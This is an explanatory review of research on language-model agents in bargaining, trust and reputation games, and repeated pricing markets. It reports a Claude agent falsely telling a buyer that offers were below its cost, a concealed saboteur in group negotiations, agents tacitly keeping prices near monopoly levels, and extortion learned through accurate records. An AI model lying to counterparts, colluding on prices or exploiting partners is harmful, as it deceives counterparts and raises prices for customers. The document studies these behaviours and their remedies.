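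The first offer matters most in two-message negotiations, where the other side can only accept or reject it. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. With coarse information, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. In six-message negotiations with full information, they were 74.5% and 32.6%.

In the auction, full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, although the bids still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, without any conversation, and a matched pair trades only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. Suppose a seller with a cost of 20 sees that a buyer values the item at 80 and asks for 70, while the buyer sees the seller's cost and bids 30. No trade takes place, even though both would have gained from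 a trade at 50.

In auctions, all six pairs of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tested also did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. In trade, the results depended on the pair. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points together, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points whenever one side had more room to negotiate. The margins of error account for differences between markets but not for randomness in the models' replies, so gaps of a few points might not appear again if the experiments were rerun.

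### A false claim that entered the buyer's reasoning

An agent that knows nothing about its counterpart's costs has to rely on what the counterpart tells it. In one negotiation where the agents had the least information, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to a GPT-5.1 agent that valued it at 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3. The seller falsely replied that its cost was higher than that and asked for 45, and the buyer raised its offer to 25.

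The seller calculated in its private reasoning that a price of 25 would give it a profit of 2.6, but it decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer inferred from these statements that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and made a last offer of 26, which the seller also rejected as below cost. A deal at 26 would have earned the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

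Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish an intention to deceive or show that the claim changed the buyer's offer. But it does show the buyer treating a false statement as evidence, because the buyer drew a conclusion from both the claim and the true record of offers. If its prompt had included the seller's exact cost, the buyer could have recognised the claim as false.

### Informed sellers who got worse deals

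A buyer that knows the seller's priorities should be able to trade terms it cares little about for terms it values. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether agents do this. Two agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers gave each agent random private weights for these terms. They ran 100 negotiations in each of three conditions, in which neither agent, one agent or both agents saw a ranked list of the other's priorities.

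The table gives each side's average utility, where 0 is the point at which it would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer about the seller changed almost nothing, but informing the seller about the buyer helped the buyer. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

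The averages seem to cover only completed deals, as they do in a second experiment by Cosentino and colleagues. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, giving the list only to the seller benefited neither side. The buyer's average was 0.561, about the same as the 0.566 it got when neither side had the list, and the seller's fell from 0.388 to 0.314.

The agents did understand the lists. Cosentino and colleagues had a model read each agent's reasoning and check whether the agent had correctly identified what the counterpart wanted on its five most important terms. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. Informed sellers took longer to reach similar accuracy, perhaps because they wrote less about the buyer's wishes.

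When making offers, sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

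Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more like trades, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. An agent can state an exchange as required and still forget it, or fail to insist on it, a few messages later.

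The lists still had some benefit for the two sides jointly. When both sides had a list, the average distance between their deal and the nearest efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053. A contract is efficient if no change would help one side without hurting the other.

These informed sellers made concessions, whereas several of Erdogan and colleagues' informed agents used what they knew to push for better terms. The kind of information may explain part of the difference. An agent given a ranked list learns what its counterpart would like to receive, while an agent given exact values also learns how little the counterpart would accept. But the two studies used different models and instructions, and nobody has yet given both kinds of information to the same agents in the car negotiation.

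### Trust scores and a hidden saboteur

An agent may also need to know whether a counterpart wants a deal at all. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a proposal passed if four of the five agents accepted it. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had plausible public priorities to conceal this.

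After each project, each agent gave every other agent a trust score between 0 and 1, and it carried only these scores, not the transcripts, into the next project. This reduced each agent's record of up to 15 rounds of proposals, votes and arguments to four numbers.

Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of producing the numbers. In one, the agent used its own criteria. In another, it applied a rubric of five measures, including how often a party helped to sink a proposal that one more vote would have saved. In the third, the agent only counted good and bad acts, and a formula did the rest. With *g* good and *b* bad acts, where older acts count for less, the score is

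(*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2).

Agents quickly identified the saboteur with all three methods. In groups with two hard bargainers, who held out for more than their minimum, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth project. The next table shows how often the groups reached agreement when agents set the scores by their own criteria. "Guidance" means that the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. The last column shows a control with random scores.

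| Model and group | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance | Random scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% |

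The largest gain in agreement, 23 percentage points, was for Grok-4.1-Fast with one hard bargainer. Random scores with the same guidance raised agreement by 10 points in the same setting, though not statistically significantly, so the scores themselves may account for only about 13 of the 23 points.

Sarker and colleagues conclude that trust scores raise agreement only when agents have guidance on how to use them. That conclusion fits Grok-4.1-Fast well, but Gemini-2.5-Flash less so. With one hard bargainer, the scores alone raised Gemini's agreement rate by 12 points, and guidance added only 4 more. The 12-point gain was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to think that Gemini needed guidance to benefit from the scores.

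Sarker and colleagues also tested whether agents lacked good information or failed to use it. They gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method, so the unguided agents had already had the information they needed. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

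Under the voting rule, a proposal can pass with at most one rejection, so if the saboteur rejects it, all four honest parties have to accept. A single hard bargainer who holds out for better terms then blocks the deal. With two hard bargainers in the group, this happened in about 90% of the projects on which Gemini agents with trust scores failed to agree. Without guidance, the agent that held out usually distrusted the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. With guidance, Grok agents more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking and that they should settle.

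The benefit also depends on how often agents fail to agree without scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-Mini already agreed on about 95% of projects without them, which left little room for improvement. Sarker and colleagues contrast their explicit scores with earlier work in which trust emerges during play. One example is Ellawela's *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), which studies repeated games of Avalon, where some players secretly work against the group.

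### Reputation when partners change

An agent that keeps meeting new partners can't rely on its own experience of them, but it may be able to see how they treated others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated play with a reputation system, using a mix of six models in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a simplified trust game. In the repeated version, agents kept the same partners and saw their last three rounds together. In the reputation version, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds with others. In both versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

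Agents scored 0.07 in single games without any history, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Repetition with the same partners raised the score to 0.59, but reputation with changing partners raised it only to 0.32. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in both of these versions, so the difference between them comes from how the agents played.

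Part of the difficulty is that a defection can be either unprovoked or a punishment. A partner that defected against a habitual defector may still be reliable, but one that defected against a cooperator gives more reason for caution. A record of the partner's moves towards others doesn't distinguish these cases unless it also shows how those others had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a fuller record that included the histories of earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. In theory this should help, but the score fell to 0.23. The drop is smaller than the stated uncertainty in either figure.

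The agents' reactions to the records made it hard for trust to develop. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. An agent that punishes a defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it in turn. Several models also defected in most of their first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many records contained defections from the start.

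Agents did better with tools that don't require them to judge a record. The score was 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments for particular moves and 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip instead. In their version of the donation game, only one player in each pair, the donor, chooses whether to incur the cost *c* to give the other the benefit *b*. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no two agents meet twice. If only the pair knows what the donor did, refusing has no consequences for the donor, and theory predicts that nobody will donate.

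Gossip can change this. Suppose that recipients report honestly and that donors help only agents with a clean reputation. A donor who pays *c* now can expect *b* in the next round, and one who refuses saves *c* but loses *b*. If each round counts for *γ* times as much as the one before, donating pays when *γb* ≥ *c*, or

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

The same comparison recurs every time the agent is a donor. But if everyone ignores the gossip, refusing remains the best choice.

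In Zhu and colleagues' system, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, the harshest of which signals that others may shun the donor. Later donors read these messages together with their own memories. Zhu and colleagues report that these messages raised cooperation in tests with eight models and that agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors. Simple labels for good and bad behaviour could not fully replace them.

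Zhu and colleagues report that agents coped with dishonest gossip by checking it against their own experience. The donation game limits this checking because an agent never meets the same partner again. An agent can catch a recipient who lies about the agent's own donation, but it can't directly check a story about two strangers. Without gossip, some models donated even though they gained nothing from it. GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Zhu and colleagues also found that models built for reasoning responded more closely to whether a good reputation would benefit them.

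Gossip may have helped where fuller records did not because it includes a judgement. Tewolde and colleagues' agents had to decide what a list of moves revealed about a partner, and Sarker and colleagues' unguided agents had to work out what a low score meant for their vote. In both cases, accurate information brought little benefit. In a one-off trade, by contrast, an agent that knows its counterpart's exact limit can base a demand directly on it. Agents readily used that information, and for several models the counterpart lost more than the informed agent gained.

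### What a leaked limit would cost

An agent that represents someone has that person's reservation price in its prompt, and its persistent memory may contain the terms of past deals. If the agent reveals this information, that person is worse off. Erdogan and colleagues' games give some idea of how large this problem is, because in some versions only one side received the exact values.

In two-message bargaining where the seller made the only offer, sellers from all ten models earned more when they alone knew the buyer's exact value than when they had coarse information. Part of the gain could come from the buyer knowing less than in the coarse version. When the buyer made the only offer, knowing the buyer's value did not help sellers from nine of the models, since they could only accept or reject. Leaking an agent's value therefore hurts it most while its counterpart can still make an offer.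 In auctions with four of the models, the side that alone knew everyone's exact values also got a larger share of the gains.

In these versions, the experimenters disclosed the values, so the results show how much an agent would lose from a leak but not how often agents would cause one. The failed sale described earlier shows how a leak could happen in ordinary bargaining. The GPT-5.1 buyer told the seller that 26 was the very best it could do, when its true limit was 26.6. This can be a reasonable way to try to close a deal in a single negotiation. But if the two meet again and the seller's program has stored the figure, the seller can start the next negotiation from it.

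An agent that revealed nothing would also serve its principal badly. When agents knew only their own values at the start of a trade, longer conversations helped them find better exchanges. Increasing the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points of the maximum possible, compared with 2.8 points when both sides already knew each other's exact values. The test used only six markets, but its results fit the earlier ones. An agent can say which resource its principal wants without saying how little the principal would accept for it.

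Exact values can also help when the counterpart never sees them. In another version of the trade game, a third copy of the model received the exact values and proposed a trade, which each side privately accepted or rejected. These mediators came close to the maximum total gain. When the same four models negotiated directly, they did better with coarse information than with exact values. However, the mediators were also told to maximise the total, so hiding the values from the negotiators was not the only change. Both principals would also have to rely on the mediator to keep their limits secret, or to forget them provably, as Schlegel and Sun propose.

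## Pricing simulations: how memory helps sellers keep prices high

Competing sellers face a social dilemma too, but when they cooperate, their customers pay more. Several research groups have let language-model agents set prices against each other for hundreds of rounds, and in many of these simulations prices settled well above the competitive level. The agents could only read a record of past prices and react to it, with no way to send each other messages or make agreements.

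### A pricing game with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, took their market from earlier research on simpler pricing algorithms, and several later studies use it too. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 a unit to make. In each round, or period, both choose a price at the same time. If seller A charges *p*<sub>A</sub> and seller B charges *p*<sub>B</sub>, A sells

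*q*<sub>A</sub> = 100 × *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)</sup> / (*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)</sup> + 1)

units and earns (*p*<sub>A</sub> − 1) × *q*<sub>A</sub>. The 1 at the end of the formula stands for customers who buy from neither seller. A lower price attracts some of these customers and some of the rival's, but the products differ enough that the rival doesn't lose everyone.

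The game has two benchmark prices. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price of 1.92 is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The table gives each seller's profit at these prices and after a price cut.

| Prices | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
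| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 40.99 | 20.20 |
| Both charge 1.66 | 29.25 | 29.25 |

When B charges 1.92, A's most profitable price is 1.66, which earns A 7.24 more in that period than matching B would. But if B matches the lower price from the next period on, A earns 40.99 + 29.25 + 29.25 = 99.49 over three periods, compared with 101.25 if both had stayed at 1.92. A's total profit from undercutting is higher after two periods but lower from the third period on.

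### Why the threat depends on memory

As in the prisoner's dilemma, B can respond to a price cut only if it knows about the cut. If nothing in B's prompt revealed A's past prices, B might keep charging 1.92 while A earned 40.99 every period. When both sellers have a record of past prices, each may keep its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut, even without an agreement.

B could also punish a price cut more harshly than by matching it. Suppose B plays grim trigger, charging 1.47 permanently after any cut. The prisoner's dilemma threshold is then (40.99 − 33.75)/(40.99 − 22.29) = 0.39. A seller does better not to undercut if it values the next period's profit at 39% or more of today's.

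Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend this reasoning to a rival that may miss a price cut. If the rival detects the cut with probability *ρ*, the threshold becomes

*G*/(*G* + *ρL*),

where *G* is the one-period gain from undercutting and *L* is the loss in each period of punishment. In the example, *G* is 7.24 and *L* is 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46. A rival that always notices gives 0.39 again, while one that notices 10% of the time raises the threshold to 0.86. If the rival never notices, even a very patient seller should undercut.

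A seller can sometimes detect a rival's price cut without seeing the rival's price. When A cuts its price to 1.66, B's sales fall from 36.7 units to 22.0 although B's price hasn't changed. If demand never varies, B can tell from its own sales that A has become cheaper. In a real market, B's sales might also fall because demand has dropped.

### What the agents could see, and what they charged

Fish and colleagues gave each agent the last 100 periods of market history: its own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices. The prompt also included two files of the agent's own notes, a plans file for pricing strategies to try next and an insights file for what it had learned about pricing. The agent rewrote both files every period and lost anything it didn't copy into the new version. Runs lasted 300 periods, so by the end the agent could learn about the first 199 only from its notes.

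The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit. They did not reveal the demand formula or that the rival was also a program, and they did not suggest coordinating or retaliating. In one version of the instructions, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

GPT-4 agents played 21 runs with each version of the instructions, against rivals given the same version. Prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both versions. The version that mentioned lower prices led to an average price of 1.69 and an average profit of 28.6 per seller. The profitability version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When agents with different versions competed, both still charged more than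 the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, so the newer model also kept prices well above the competitive level. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o set near-monopoly prices under instructions that implicitly encouraged collusion. Fine-tuning the model to follow explicit economic or moral preferences lowered its prices.

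The tendency is weaker in some models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the runs with the profitability instructions. With the other instructions, 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level.

These sellers kept prices high with 100 past periods in view, whereas many of Liu and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating with far fewer rounds in view. This may be because a seller can answer a small price cut with a small cut of its own, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect. But Fish and colleagues never shortened the window, so their results don't show whether agents would charge more or less if they saw only two periods.

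### Did the agents fear a price war?

To find out why the agents avoided low prices, Fish and colleagues edited the agents' notes. They returned each finished run to a point between periods 2 and 13, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and emptied its insights file. The agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. The researchers emptied the insights file in both cases, so the prices moved in opposite directions because the agents acted on the inserted sentences.

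This is good evidence that notes affect prices, but the effect is small, at about 4% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. The evidence also covers only the first price after the change, early in the game. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the profitability instructions, an agent charged about 0.01 less after its rival had charged 0.10 less, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. Both effects were weaker with the other instructions. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme.

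However, the average response looks too weak to deter undercutting. Together, the two estimates imply that a lasting cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.02 (0.103/(1 − 0.484) × 0.10). If A cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and B lowered its price by a fifth as much, A would still earn about 39 a period, well above the 33.75 it would earn by staying at 1.92. The agents might react more strongly to a deep cut than to the everyday price changes behind these estimates. If they don't, they held back because they expected a price war that their rivals probably wouldn't have started.

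### Erasing the notes

In a separate experiment, Fish and colleagues tested how much the notes files matter by erasing one or both of them between periods. This test had only one seller, so the agent just had to find the most profitable price, which is about 1.80 for a single product. They ran 12 sessions of each kind with GPT-4 and counted a session as successful if prices in the last 100 periods stayed close to this monopoly price.

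| What the program kept | Sessions that reached the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
| Neither | 6 of 12 |

Agents in all four conditions could read a market history covering 100 periods of their own prices, sales and profits. The agents without notes still wrote plans and insights in every period, but the program then erased them. The difference therefore comes from losing the notes, not from having less room to reason before choosing a price.

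Twelve sessions are enough to detect an effect this large. If the notes made no difference, a gap as wide as 12 to 6 would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. But 12 and 11 differ by only one session, so we can't tell from this experiment whether plans matter more than insights. A perfect score also doesn't prove that an agent always succeeds, because an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 sessions about one time in 20.

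The experiment shows that notes help an agent search for a good price, but the agent had no rival to threaten or follow, so it can't show whether notes help two sellers sustain high prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a test with competing sellers that used the prompts of Fish and colleagues without the space for written plans. The agents ran on a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and still colluded tacitly, so written plans don't seem to be necessary for high prices, at least with that model.

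### Sellers with different goals, data and software

Two firms in a real market are unlikely to use identical agents, so Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers one feature at a time, using a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent saw up to 100 past periods and its own latest pricing plan. They ran each condition ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

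| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent against a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters against one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |

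Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which price earns most in each situation. Against such a program, the language-model agent tried to hold a stable high price, but the program's price kept jumping and the two sellers never settled. A smaller language model learned to follow the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

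The third row is the most relevant to memory. The uninformed seller still saw its own prices, sales and profits, but not what its rival had charged. In one run, it chose 1.60 in the second period and stayed near that price. The informed seller tested 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. By the demand formula, the informed seller then earned about 27.7 a period and the uninformed seller 24.8. Each would have earned 32.7 if both had charged 1.80. The informed seller earned more than its rival but less than when both could see everything.

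Keppo and colleagues report that adding sellers also weakens collusion, with average prices of 2.00 for three sellers, 1.63 for four and 1.51 for five. They compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so the five-seller average was about 15% above the competitive price, not the 3% that their comparison gives. The three-seller average of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market of three.

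A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, makes the benefit of unequal data less certain. The average price was 2.31 when both sellers could see each other's past prices and 2.09 when only one could. Both averages are above the monopoly price, beyond which raising prices reduces the sellers' own profits. If both sellers had charged the average price, each would have earned about 24 in the first case and 32 in the second. Hiding one seller's data lowered the price for buyers in this test, but it probably also raised the sellers' profits.

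### Remedies that leave memory alone

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second reduced each seller's profit to

profit − *φX*,

where *φ* is the chance that a regulator detects the overpricing, which rises with the market price, and *X* is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The third added another seller, which chose its price at random around 1.47. The table gives results for the profitability instructions, with seven runs per condition.

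| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

None of these remedies limits memory, and the agents kept their 100-period history and both notes files throughout. The damages did influence the agents through this record, though, because Garra never told them about the penalty. They saw only that high prices had earned less than before, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. An agent with no record of its past profits could not have learned from such a penalty.

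The random seller lowered prices most, but it took customers from the other two, so part of its effect is ordinary competition. It also ignored the others' past prices, so they couldn't influence it by rewarding or punishing it. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it is based on one model and seven runs per condition.

### Would hiding rivals' past prices protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues see their data-access result as a reason to restrict what pricing software can learn about competitors. They connect it with the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. But such a rule would normally apply to every seller, and they tested only markets in which one seller was uninformed. Two uninformed sellers might compete harder, or each might settle on a high price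 and never discover that undercutting is profitable.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In its main market, the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that read the raw history, including rivals' prices, and set a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that read a summary of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. But the second group also updated their strategy only every 25 or 50 periods, and gave probabilities for many prices instead of choosing one. Any of these differences could have lowered prices.

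In their tests of older learning algorithms, two copies of one called UCB kept prices close to the maximum allowed, even though UCB learns only from its own profits. Seeing rivals' prices can also speed up competition. When both algorithms used the rival's price to work out what other prices would have earned, prices reached competitive levels within 10,000 periods, compared with a median of 600,000 when neither did.

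Theory also suggests that removing the means to punish may not be enough to prevent collusive prices. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) modelled two pricing algorithms with no channel for explicit or implicit collusion, and the model still produced collusive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a rule permitting any algorithm that ignores competitors' prices, since it can't threaten anyone, but treats this only as a first attempt at a definition.

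Shortening the history would probably do less than hiding it. Grim trigger needs only one remembered period, so sellers could still punish a price cut if the window were cut from 100 periods to one. An agent with a notes file could also write down its rival's price each period and rebuild the longer record, so an effective limit would have to cover the notes too. But erasing the notes in the single-seller test halved the number of sessions in which the agent found the best price, so such a limit would also make it harder for honest sellers to find theirs.

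Regulators often can't hide prices from competitors without hiding them from customers too. Petrol stations, for example, display their prices on the roadside. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins in German towns and districts with two competing stations rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while prices at stations without local competitors didn't change. If regulators hid those prices, drivers would find it harder to choose the cheaper station, and each station would gain less from charging less.

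## Tests of manipulation through true records

A counterpart can influence an agent's record without access to the agent's memory, because its own moves make up half of the record. If the counterpart knows that the agent looks for patterns in past rounds and adapts to them, it can choose moves that teach the agent a harmful habit. This is harder to detect than falsified records, since every line the agent reads is accurate. The counterpart's goal is to keep the agent cooperating but on worse terms, whereas the hidden saboteur in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations aimed to make every deal fail.

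### An extortionate strategy in numbers

Press and Dyson, who proved that remembering more than a fixed counterpart brings no advantage, also found strategies that profit from the other player's willingness to adapt. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, one of these extortionate strategies works as follows:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
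| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the victim always cooperates, so that only the first and third rows apply. If the extorter cooperates in a share *x* of rounds in the long run, then

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. The extorter gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. The victim gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. If the victim always defects instead, the extorter soon stops cooperating for good, and both get 1.

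The next table adds victims that cooperate at random in some share of rounds.

| Victim cooperates in | Victim's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each time the victim cooperates more, its average score rises, but the extorter's rises three times as much. An agent could learn from its record that cooperation is rewarded. After rounds in which the extorter cooperated, it cooperates again 85% of the time if the victim also cooperated and 50% of the time if the victim defected. After rounds in which the extorter defected, those figures are 27% and 0%. The lesson is correct, but the record doesn't show that a fairer partner would give more.

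The three-to-one ratio holds whatever the victim does. For each outcome, take the extorter's payoff minus 1 and subtract three times the victim's payoff minus 1. The results are −4 for mutual cooperation, −13 when only the extorter cooperates, 7 when only the victim does, and 0 for mutual defection. Divided by 26, these are the changes that the rule makes to the extorter's chance of cooperating, if its last move counts as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. A probability can't rise or fall indefinitely, so the changes average out to zero over a long game, and therefore

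extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

In a game of 100 rounds, the two sides of this equation can differ by at most 26/100, or 0.26 points, in expectation.

### When it pays to refuse

An agent has to look beyond the next round to fall for this kind of manipulation. In Kang's analysis, agents that consider only the next move would always defect, while agents that compare long-run results would find that they do best by cooperating every time. Looking ahead lets an agent find a reason to cooperate with a fair partner, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to an unfair one.

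Extortion works only if the extorter is committed to its rule. A victim that refuses to cooperate loses 0.91 points a round, but the extorter loses 2.73, so an extorter trying to raise its score has a reason to offer better terms.

Suppose the extorter would eventually give in and cooperate fully. Over 100 rounds, a victim that yields from the start earns about 191 points. One that refuses for *n* rounds and then gets mutual cooperation earns *n* + 3(100 − *n*), which is more than 191 if *n* is 54 or less. But if the extorter never gives in, a victim that refuses for the whole game earns about 91 points less than one that yields from the start. The victim can't tell from the record which kind of extorter it faces, because both kinds play the same way until one gives in.

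Playing tit-for-tat against an extorter amounts to refusing the extortion. Tit-for-tat's long-run average always equals its counterpart's, so both players average 1 point, the only equal score that fits the extorter's equation. Two players who both use the extorter's rule also end up averaging 1 point each, because neither cooperates again after a round of mutual defection.

### How adaptive agents learned to extort each other

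The outcome can be better when extorters are still learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, players scored 1 point each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player −1. The agents were small recurrent neural networks, not language models, and they read a game one round at a time, updating an internal state as they went. Like language models, they could adapt during a game without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

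Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program had its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the game so far.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was a standard method that makes moves more likely if they led to higher rewards. In the second, predictive policy improvement, the network learned to predict how games continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead and favoured moves with better simulated results. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods.

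In one control, the agents knew from the start which opponent they faced and, if it was a program, its exact probabilities. In another, they trained only against a learning agent. Both controls led to mutual defection. The first is more informative because the agents still met varied opponents but no longer needed to infer anything from the record. For the predictive method, the second control changed two things at once, because the researchers also replaced the method's initial training data, which came from games between the simple programs, with random moves.

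The researchers then separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent against the simple programs only. It learned to identify its opponent within a game and settle on the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to reward and withhold rewards in a way that drew the frozen agent into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

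In the second step, the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the standard one. Each player would have earned 1 point from mutual cooperation, so the agent using the predictive method extorted a larger share of a smaller total. The agent using the standard method played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a more complex way to exploit its particular opponent. In the third step, agents trained with the standard method at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random starting conditions.

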